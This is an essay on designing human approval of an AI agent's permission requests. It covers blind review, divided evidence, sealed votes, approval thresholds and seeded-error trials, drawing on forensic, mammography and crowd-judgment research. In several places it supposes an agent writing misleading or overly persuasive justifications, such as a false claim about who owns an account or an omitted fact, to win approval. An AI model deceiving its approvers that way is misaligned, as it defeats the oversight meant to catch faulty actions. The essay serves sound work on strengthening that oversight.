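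In forensic laboratories, a second examiner often checks the first one's conclusion, but laboratories differ in whether the second examiner knows that conclusion beforehand. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* calls checks made with this knowledge worse than ineffective, because they can reinforce an error while giving the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. In one proficiency test, an examiner wrongly matched two items, and a colleague who knew the first examiner's conclusion agreed without further discussion.

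The same paper found only one empirical study of verification in firearms work. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was *blind* (unaware of the first examiner's conclusion). For example, if informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. The study used real casework, so the extra disagreement does not prove that blind examiners were more accurate, but it suggests that the informed check added very little.

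Fingerprint research gives an estimate of how many errors a blind check catches. According to *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of pairs that came from the same finger. A second, independent examiner would contradict 81% of those errors. When the original examiners saw the same prints again months later, they avoided 70% of their earlier errors, only somewhat fewer than a second examiner would contradict.

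If the two examiners' errors were fully independent, the second would repeat about 9% of the first one's errors instead of 19%. By a rough calculation, the 19% rate corresponds to an error correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.34 in the example with a shared justification. Both examiners looked at the same prints, so people can evidently study the same raw material and still make fairly independent mistakes, provided that nobody has told them what to see in it. Unlike the prints, however, an approver's logs might have an author who is trying to win approval.

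Mammography has the largest datasets. In much of Europe, two readers examine every screening mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 1.12 million women at 43 English centres. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if they could not see the first decision and 74.7% if they could. When the first reader saw no problem, second readers recalled 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the first decision.

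That second result is mildly reassuring, because an agent's request is more like an all-clear than an alarm. But a colleague's all-clear comes without an argument, and readers expect to clear about 95% of women anyway.

In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements between the first two readers, so a recall skips this step when the second reader copies the first. At centres where second readers were blind to the first reader's decision, 22.1% of the women recalled after arbitration had cancer, compared with 20.6% at other centres. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in how many cancers the programme detected. Centres were not assigned to blinding at random, and even the first readers recalled fewer women at the blind centres, so differences between centres probably explain part of the result.

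A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, also described by Cooper and colleagues, is a closer match for unanimous approval because the programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. It therefore missed a cancer only if both readers did. The programme detected 83.1% of cancers when second readers didn't know the first reader's decision, compared with 75.5% when they did. With blind second readers, missed cancers fell by almost a third, while the share of women recalled unnecessarily rose from 2.2% to 2.6%.

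*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows the trade-off in such a check. Across 99,013 mammograms, the first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. Second readers, who did not know the first reader's decisions, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. There were between six and seven false alarms for each additional cancer, and every image had to be read twice.

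Some organisations might prefer to make blinding optional. In Scotland's breast screening programme, second readers start without the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 screenings from the programme and found that second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The data do not show who looked, and pairs who agreed more did not detect significantly fewer cancers. However, the study had only 11 readers and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Together with the firearms result, this study suggests that an approval screen should hide colleagues' names and seniority as well as their votes.

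### Dividing the evidence among the approvers

An organisation can give each approver a different part of the record, suited to their expertise. The engineer reads the error logs, the finance manager the payment records and the security officer the account's history. Each can study one part properly in the time it would take to skim all three.

The danger is that a fault may be visible in only one part. Assume that each approver misses 25% of the faults that their own records could reveal, and always approves when those records look normal:

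| Where the fault is visible | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 1.6% |
| Two parts | 6.3% |
| One part | 25% |

In the last row, two of the three signatures add nothing, and the process is much worse than one with a shared justification. If every fault is visible either in all three parts or in only one, dividing the evidence improves on the 7.5% in the earlier example only when more than about three quarters of the faults are visible in all three. An organisation can check this against its past incidents by asking which approvers would have had a chance to see each one.

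Some faults are visible only when the separate pieces of evidence are combined. Suppose the finance manager has the register of accounts, which lists a contractor as the account's owner. Contractors often have accounts, so nothing looks wrong. The security officer has a list of people who left in the spring, which includes the contractor but has no record of this account. Neither record shows a problem without the other, so both approvers vote yes.

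Letting approvers talk may not solve this. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among candidates for student president. When the researchers divided the information about the best candidate's merits among the members, most groups chose somebody else. Stasser and Titus argued that discussion favours facts that everyone already has and that support the members' existing preferences. The security officer has no reason to ask the finance manager for an ordinary-looking name, which the finance manager has no reason to mention.

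A better remedy is for software to combine the records that are already known to matter together before anyone votes. A simple program can look up the account's owner in the register, check whether that person still works for the company, and show the answer to all three approvers. The approvers then share evidence again, but this evidence comes from systems the agent cannot write to and contains no argument. They can then divide up the remaining records, where nobody knows in advance which combinations will matter.

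### Keeping one approver away from the justification

An organisation that finds separate evidence for everyone too expensive can get most of the benefit by withholding the justification from one approver. Suppose this approver works only from the command and the record, and misses 25% of faulty requests independently of the other two. The other two still share the justification, and 9.4% of faulty requests get past both of them. The share that gets past all three is then 0.094 × 0.25, or about 2.4%.

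| Approvers who read the justification | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Three | 7.5% |
| Two | 2.4% |
| One | 1.3% |
| None | 1.6% |

A blind approver can help without being especially good. When all three approvers read the same page, the third misses 79% of the faulty requests that got past the first two, so a blind approver with any lower miss rate is an improvement. The table also suggests letting one approver read the justification, because reading it lowers that approver's miss rate and a misleading page can't fool the others at the same time.

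However, approvers who do not see the justification cannot notice a false claim in it. In the payment-system example, the agent writes that the matching program owns the account, but the register names a contractor. An approver who sees only the register may think nothing of that. Withholding the justification from some approvers therefore works best when others read it and compare it with the record. Blind approvers will also refuse some sound requests because they cannot tell what the change is for. A one-line purpose chosen from a fixed menu, such as "repair a failing program", would help and leave little room for persuasion.

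*Beyond AI advice* offers a more general argument for keeping human and AI judgments apart. It reanalyses more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos, to compare AI advice with a tiebreaker procedure. In this procedure, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

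That procedure would be a mistake for an agent's own requests. It did about 12 points worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong, and an agent asking for approval is wrong about every faulty request. Because the agent would always vote in favour, one mistaken person would be enough for approval. If two people each independently miss 25% of faulty requests, about 44% would get through (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25). Keeping the judgments separate is still useful, and an organisation can do that without giving the agent a vote.

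### Separate summaries from different AI models

Approvers who lack the time or skill to read raw logs could each receive a summary from a different company's AI model. This would probably catch some honest mistakes, since three models are unlikely to confuse the same two accounts by chance. But studies of AI judges suggest that models from different companies are wrong on the same cases far more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

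Kohli's nine models came from seven developers and were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

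Kohli also reworded the task, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, but the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

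Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of comparisons in one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. Adjusting for how hard each item was for weaker models barely changed the correlation between the leading models' errors.

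The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones (models that anybody can download and run). By a rough calculation from its figures, a second leading model would be right on about 40% of the items that the first got wrong, while a small model would be right on about 55%, despite being much less accurate overall. The drawback is that a small model would raise more false alarms. It would be wrong in about seven out of eight disagreements with a leading model, whereas when two leading models disagreed, each would be wrong about half the time.

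A small model might therefore be useful for flagging requests that deserve another look, but it would be a poor choice to write the only summary an approver reads. Both papers also measured verdicts on short texts. Three models summarising a long log might differ more in what they leave out, or they might all omit the same easily overlooked line about the contractor. An organisation can test this by giving the models old requests with known faults and counting how often two summaries omit the same decisive fact.

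Separate authors also need to work from separate records. Otherwise a false support ticket will appear in all three summaries, and approvers who compare them may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

### Counting the same fact twice

Economists use the term *correlation neglect* for mistaking repetition for confirmation. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model how it affects someone who combines their own evidence with an AI's. They treat evidence as a set of equally informative clues and define *overlap* as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

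Suppose an approver has four clues and is right 76% of the time. An AI with two clues is right 69% of the time by itself, whether or not the approver has the same clues. If both clues are new to the approver, adding them to the other four raises the approver's accuracy to 81%. If the approver already has both and doesn't realise it, the approver counts them twice and accuracy falls to 75%, slightly below the original 76%.

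In this model, a weak AI's advice makes people less accurate if they neglect the overlap between its evidence and their own, and that overlap exceeds 1 − *b*/2. Here *b* is the weight they give the AI compared with their own evidence. The limit is one half for people who give both full weight. Distrust raises the limit, so some distrust can help when an AI only repeats what the approver already knows.

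Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from an experiment in which 315 people answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's answer and then answered again. The advice raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%, although they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Overlap was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for a smaller model, and the data ruled out the extreme case in which people ignore overlap completely. Double-counting was therefore not a serious problem in this experiment.

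An approver's evidence can easily overlap with the AI's. If the finance manager reads the support ticket and then a justification based on that ticket, the overlap is close to 1. Kong and colleagues recommend training AI systems to supply information that people lack. For an approval process, that means telling each approver which statements in the justification come from records they have already read. Approvers cannot vouch for a statement about a record they have never seen, so new information should come with the entry that supports it. Kong and colleagues also assume that the AI reports its evidence honestly, and their model offers no protection against one that doesn't.

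### A revised packet for the payment-system request

In the original process, three people received one page and a link to the logs. The revised packet starts with a short panel that software fills in from company systems, without any text from the agent. It shows the exact command, everything members of the new group can do, the account's registered owner, and whether that owner still works for the company. All three approvers see this panel because these facts matter for nearly every permission change and are most revealing together.

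The rest of the evidence differs:

| Approver | Records to examine first | What to decide from them | Sees the agent's page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The matching program's error log, and a test run with and without the permission | Would this command repair the failure? | After recording a verdict |
| Finance manager | Recent payment runs, and a call to the team responsible for the program | Does the work need this access now? | After recording a verdict |
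| Security officer | The account's login history, and the personnel file of whoever used it last | Who would gain the power to release payments? | Never |

The panel should reveal the contractor immediately, but if the register is out of date and wrongly names the matching program as the owner, all three approvers will see the same error. The security officer's records therefore come from a different source. A login history showing a person using a laptop in March is hard to reconcile with a program that runs at night. If the command adds the account to a larger group than the agent describes, the panel shows that too, and the engineer and the finance manager can compare it with the agent's page.

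The packet takes more work, because someone has to prepare the test run and each approver might need, at a guess, ten minutes instead of two. Dividing the evidence by expertise also means nobody else can tell whether the engineer has misread the error log. Where a misreading would be disastrous, a second engineer should examine the same log without knowing the first one's verdict, as fingerprint examiners do. For a request to rename a folder, the original page and one signature are probably enough.

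The agent's page also changes. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that an AI agent should state, for every important choice, what condition would have made it choose differently, and that its reports should name what it did not verify. Lumbroso supports this with illustrations from practice, not controlled experiments, and an agent could invent a condition as easily as a reason. But the reader can test a stated condition. The agent might write that it would not have made the request if anyone other than the matching program owned the account, and that it inferred the owner from the account's name without checking the register. The finance manager, who has just seen a contractor's name in the panel, could then refuse within seconds.

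## Collecting the votes and testing their independence

Even approvers who have read separate evidence can influence one another when they vote. If the security officer sees two approvals before voting, the third vote may partly repeat the first two. An organisation therefore has to decide when approvers see one another's votes and how many approvals are enough. It can then test whether the approvers' misses are independent.

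### Sealed votes

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran the best-known experiment on how seeing other people's answers affects a group's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student estimated every quantity five times and earned money for coming close. On some questions they saw nobody else's answers, and on others they saw the group's average or everyone's earlier estimates. Seeing other answers made the estimates much more alike without significantly improving the group's combined estimate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, and the students became more confident.

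Later researchers found that social influence can make estimates more accurate. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had students estimate 16 quantities alone, discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of 8 to 10, and then estimate again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while students who estimated twice without discussion did not improve. Gürçay and colleagues suspected that Lorenz's groups had needed to hear reasons as well as numbers, but they did not test the effect of reasons separately.

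Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge the accuracy of the group or of its members. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If everyone adopts the group's average, the group's error stays the same, but its members' average error falls. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) cites Farrell's 2011 reply to Lorenz and colleagues, which pointed out this benefit to individuals.

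The effect of social influence also depends on the group's starting estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When a few first estimates were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because this limited the effect of these outliers. Otherwise, equal influence worked better. In an earlier mathematical model, presented in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), the effect also depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

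But an approval is a yes or a no, so approvers cannot compromise on an answer in between. Becker and colleagues tested this kind of judgment with groups of 20, who answered questions such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science improves their lives. Participants then saw how the others had voted and could change their answers. The share of correct votes rose by 9.3 percentage points in groups whose majority was right at first and fell by 6.3 points in groups whose majority was wrong. One group began with 53% in favour of the wrong answer and ended with 74%. People who were wrong changed their answers more often than people who were right (21% versus 13%), but the majority still tended to grow because those who switched were mostly in the minority. Becker and colleagues conclude that groups that must vote are most accurate when their members stay independent.

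The case for hiding votes is even stronger when every approver must agree. Showing the votes reveals no objection if everyone approves a faulty request, and if one person refuses, it can only push that person to give in. Suppose three approvers independently miss 20% of faulty requests. For 9.6% of faulty requests, two will approve and the third will refuse. If 13% of those lone refusers gave in, the same share as among participants who had the right answer in the experiment, the share of faulty requests approved by all three would rise from 0.8% to 2.0%. A refuser facing two colleagues would probably give in more often than that.

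Giving way is tempting because lone refusals are usually mistaken. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests and 500 of 10,000 requests are faulty, a single approver will object to about 1,290 sound requests and 48 faulty ones. Colleagues who overrule every lone objection will be right 96% of the time and will let through all 48. The organisation therefore needs to settle objections by examining them. The vote could work like this:

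1. Each approver enters a yes or no and one or two sentences naming the record that decided it.
2. The software locks these answers and hides them until all three have voted. A missing vote does not count as consent.
3. If anyone refuses, the others see the objection without the name or the tally. The refusal stands unless somebody answers it from the primary record.
4. If all three approve a high-stakes request, they read one another's reasons before the action goes ahead.

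The last step helps when approvers hold pieces of evidence that look harmless separately. It can also reveal that all three relied on the same sentence of the justification. The procedure resembles the Delphi method, in which a moderator circulates members' anonymous judgments and reasons, and members may then revise their own. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi groups outperformed independent groups in 23 studies and tied with them in two. Most of this research is about estimates, so it is weaker evidence about approvals.

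### How many approvals to require

When all three approvers must agree, each has a veto. An organisation could instead accept any two approvals, or give a veto to one named approver, such as the security officer, and require one other approval. The table compares these rules using the miss rates from the earlier examples and an assumed 5% chance that each approver, independently, refuses a sound request.

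| Approvals required | Faulty requests approved, independent misses | Faulty requests approved, shared justification | Sound requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 7.5% | 14.3% |
| The security officer and one other | 7.2% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 13.4% | 0.7% |

When reviewers miss faults independently, requiring all three approvals lets through about a thirteenth as many faulty requests as requiring two, compared with more than half as many when the reviewers share a justification. The stricter rule blocks the same number of sound requests in both cases. If 5% of requests are again faulty, requiring the third approval is worthwhile when approving a faulty request is more than about 27 times as harmful as refusing a sound one if misses are independent, or about 43 times if the justification is shared.

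A veto is more useful when the person holding it has not read the justification. Suppose the security officer works only from the record, independently misses 25% of faulty requests and wrongly refuses 10% of sound ones. The middle rule then approves 7.6% of faulty requests and blocks 10.2% of sound ones. This is about as safe as requiring all three approvals from people who have all read the same justification, and it blocks fewer sound requests.

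Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a general method for choosing the number of approvals. They score each rule by its expected loss:

loss = share of sound requests refused + κ × share of faulty requests approved.

Here κ is the ratio of faulty to sound requests, multiplied by how many times worse it is to approve a faulty request than to refuse a sound one. If 5% of requests are faulty and approving one is 30 times as bad, κ is 5/95 × 30, or 1.58. With independent misses, the loss is 0.16 if three approvals are required and 0.17 if two are, so requiring three is slightly better. With the shared justification, the loss is 0.26 for three and 0.22 for two, so requiring two is better.

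This result doesn't justify generally relaxing approval rules when approvers make the same mistakes. Li and Hai prove that the best rule never becomes more lenient as faulty approvals become more harmful, and wrongly granting access to a payment system may do far more than 43 times the harm of a wrong refusal. The result also depends on how approvers treat sound requests. If they all wrongly refused the same 5% of sound requests, requiring three approvals would block only 5% instead of 14.3%. When approvers' errors coincide completely, every rule gives the same result as asking one person.

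Li and Hai tested the method on committees of AI models, which may share errors differently from people. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated error rates and correlations from half the items and used them to choose a rule for the other half. With losses multiplied by 100, majority voting scored 60.25. Choosing a rule that weighed the two kinds of error by the loss each causes, but treated errors as independent, reduced this to 52.50. Also accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two kinds of error, which an organisation can do before it measures any correlation.

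Their analysis also shows that a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence that a request is sound than a vote with one refusal. Suppose ten approvers each refuse 5% of sound requests, while one faulty request in ten has a justification so persuasive that each approver accepts it 99% of the time. Ten approvals out of ten are then about 7 times as likely for a sound request as for a faulty one, but nine out of ten are about 34 times as likely. This is because sound requests often draw a refusal from one of the ten approvers, while the persuasive justification usually prevents any. With three approvers and the rates in the table, however, a unanimous yes is still the better evidence.

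### Giving an AI a separate vote

An organisation might want a second AI to judge requests without showing its verdict to the approvers. The tiebreaker procedure in *Beyond AI advice* does this, and it gives the same result as a majority vote among the AI and two people.

The researchers simulated the procedure rather than running it live. They combined the AI's answers with every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without help, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. The AI was right 77% of the time across the ten datasets. People who disagreed with it had trouble telling its good advice from its bad advice, and an independent second opinion meant they didn't have to. The procedure was usually more accurate even than people who had seen explanations. In 16 such comparisons, it was more accurate in 11, about equally accurate in two and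 less accurate in three. The three in which it was less accurate all came from a task where people working alone did barely better than guessing.

The procedure's accuracy depended heavily on the second person's skill. It was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than AI advice when that person was one of the best performers, depending on how good the first person was, and 1 to 3 points less accurate when the second person was one of the weakest. An organisation with one expert could therefore reserve that person for the disagreements.

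Like any majority vote, the procedure can approve a request despite one voter's valid objection, which is a weakness for consequential approvals. Suppose two people each miss 25% of faulty requests, a separate checking model misses 30%, and their misses are independent. A majority vote among the three would approve 17.5% of faulty requests. Requiring both people to approve, with no vote for the model, would reduce this to 6.3%. If the model could also send requests back for investigation, 1.9% would get past all three. A checking model is therefore safer as an additional source of objections than as a replacement for an approver.

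### A seeded-error trial

All these figures depend on how often approvers miss the same faulty requests. Real votes rarely reveal this, because nobody knows which approved requests were faulty. Testers can instead use *seeded errors*, which are faulty requests they place among the real ones. *Human review*, by Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, lists a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as one way to check that human reviewers' input is meaningful.

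A trial for the payment-system approvals could go as follows:

1. Collect faults from past incidents and near misses, such as an account with the wrong owner or a command broader than its description.
2. Build requests around them, and have someone with full information confirm that each is faulty and that the approvers' records could reveal it.
3. Have a copy of the AI agent write the justifications. Testers can feed it a false support ticket or ask it to argue for the faulty change.
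4. Prepare sound requests in the same way.
5. Send all of them through the normal queue, a few each week, and make sure the software cancels any seeded action that wins approval.
6. Record each approver's sealed vote, reason and review time.
7. Count how often each approver missed a fault and how often all three did, then tell the approvers which requests were tests.

The mix of faults can change the result considerably. In *EverydayBench* (2026), an AI judge examined 472 outputs with planted faults and caught 97.4% of citations swapped for ones from an unrelated subject, but only 85.8% of altered values. It wrongly flagged 11.7% of 120 unmodified outputs. Without the sound requests in step 4, an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

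The written reasons help to distinguish approvers who found the fault from those who refused for an unrelated reason. An approver who refuses the contractor request because "Friday is a bad day for changes" has not found the fault, and might approve the next request like it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in a test where machine-learning researchers reviewed an AI-written paper with planted errors. For each problem, the reviewers had to record where it was and explain it.

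### Reading the result

Suppose the trial includes 200 faulty requests and each of the three approvers misses 20% of them. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same request 200 × 0.2³, or 1.6, times on average. Five or more joint misses would occur only about 2% of the time. Fifteen would occur less than once in a billion trials, so they would be strong evidence of dependence. If the approvers have different miss rates, the expected number is 200 times the product of those rates, so rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would give an average of 1.2 joint misses.

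Fifteen joint misses could still come from hard requests and not from the shared text. To separate the two causes, testers can decide at random, for each request, whether the panel receives the common justification or separate evidence. Difficulty will then be similar in both groups on average. With 200 faulty requests in each group and the rates from the earlier examples, the results might look like this:

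| What the panel receives | Individual miss rate | Joint misses if independent | If the shared text is the main cause | If difficulty is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common justification | 20% | 1.6 | 15 | 15 |
| Separate evidence | 25% | 3.1 | 3 | 16 |

The experiment should randomize requests rather than panels, because otherwise one group might have better approvers. In a third group, all approvers could read the same records but no justification. That would show whether any improvement came from removing the AI's text or from giving approvers different records.

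This comparison needs a minimum of about 200 faulty requests per group. By a standard calculation, that number gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between joint miss rates of 7.5% and 1.6%. The requests must also be varied. If testers make 20 versions of each of ten faults, and results for versions of the same fault have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 requests provide about as much information as 19 unrelated ones.

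A trial with no joint misses only puts an upper limit on the true joint miss rate, and that limit depends on the number of faulty requests tested. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint misses in *n* faulty requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 requests, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of faulty requests gives a good approximation of this limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.8%, the figure for three independent approvers, would take about 375 faulty requests with no joint misses, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

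A smaller organisation can learn something sooner by counting the faulty requests that two particular approvers both miss. Out of 200 faulty requests, the expected count is 8 if the two approvers err independently and 19 in the earlier example with a shared justification. A difference of that size would justify a larger trial, although it can't show how often all three approvers miss the same request.

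### Objections to planting errors

Seeded errors may differ from the faults that matter. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A trial that plants only false statements could therefore miss the kind of fault in the payment-system example, where the agent left out the contractor.

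Testers are also unlikely to write as persuasively as an agent rewarded in training for winning approval. They can partly compensate by having the agent draft several justifications for each faulty request and submitting the one a scoring program rates most convincing. The miss rates will still be uncertain, but the comparison between the common justification and separate evidence should be more reliable, because the same kinds of artificial fault appear in both groups.

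Approvers who realise they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, which would make the measured miss rates too low. A fictitious account with no history is easy to recognise, so it helps to use real accounts and ordinary ticket numbers, and to spread the tests over many months. At the end, testers can ask approvers to guess which requests were seeded. If they do much better than chance, the miss rates are not very reliable. Some approvers will identify a test because they found the fault, so how often they identify seeded requests without faults is a more useful measure.

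If three approvers each spend ten minutes on a request, 400 faulty requests take 200 hours, not counting the sound ones. A separate session would keep the tests out of the live queue, but people may do better when rested and in a quiet room than they do when tired and between meetings. Planted requests can also damage trust if managers use them to catch individuals. It would be fairer to announce the programme in advance without giving the dates, and to use the results to judge the process.

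An organisation that handles ten requests a month cannot run a trial of this size without overloading its approvers. It could pool results with similar organisations, or measure each approver's miss rate on a few dozen requests and accept that the joint miss rate remains uncertain.

### Signs in ordinary records

Between trials, the approval system's own records can show where to look more closely. None of these signs measures independence, and each can mislead:

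| Sign | What may be wrong | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time hardly rises with the length of the request | Approvers are skimming | Long requests may repeat standard text, or approvers may read them elsewhere |
| Approvers almost never refuse | They accept whatever arrives | The requests may be good |
| Reasons repeat the justification's wording | Approvers relied on it alone | Both may quote the same record, and an approver can easily reword a copied reason |
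| Nobody opens the linked records | The justification is the only evidence | A colleague may have sent them separately, and an opened file may go unread |

American search warrants show how hard such records are to interpret. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, an analysis in the *Harvard Law Review*, covers 33,465 electronic warrant applications that Utah police submitted between 2017 and 2020. Judges approved 93% on the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district.

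In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), de Figueiredo, one of the researchers, calls the relationship between an application's length and its reading time extremely weak. This is stronger evidence of skimming than a three-minute review, because three minutes may be enough for a short application from a familiar officer. Even after allowing for repeated text and simple cases, the researchers estimate that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the approved warrants.

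Utah's judiciary disputes the study. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), the judiciary had told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data, and its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. An average of 12 minutes and a median of three can both be correct, since nine reviews of three minutes and one of 93 would produce them. But the long review might only mean that a judge left the file open while doing something else.

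Refusal rates are easier to record. ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, guidance from Abu Dhabi's financial centre, recommends monitoring how often human reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. But a healthy-looking refusal rate is weak evidence of careful review. If 5% of requests are faulty, an approver who catches 80% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests will refuse 8.75% overall. An approver who refused requests at random at the same rate would miss about 91% of the faulty ones.

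A sudden change in the refusal rate is more informative than the rate itself. If refusals fall from 9% to 3% after an update to the agent, its requests may have improved or its justifications may have become more persuasive. The approval records look the same in both cases, but a few dozen requests with deliberately planted faults would show whether approvers now miss many more of them.
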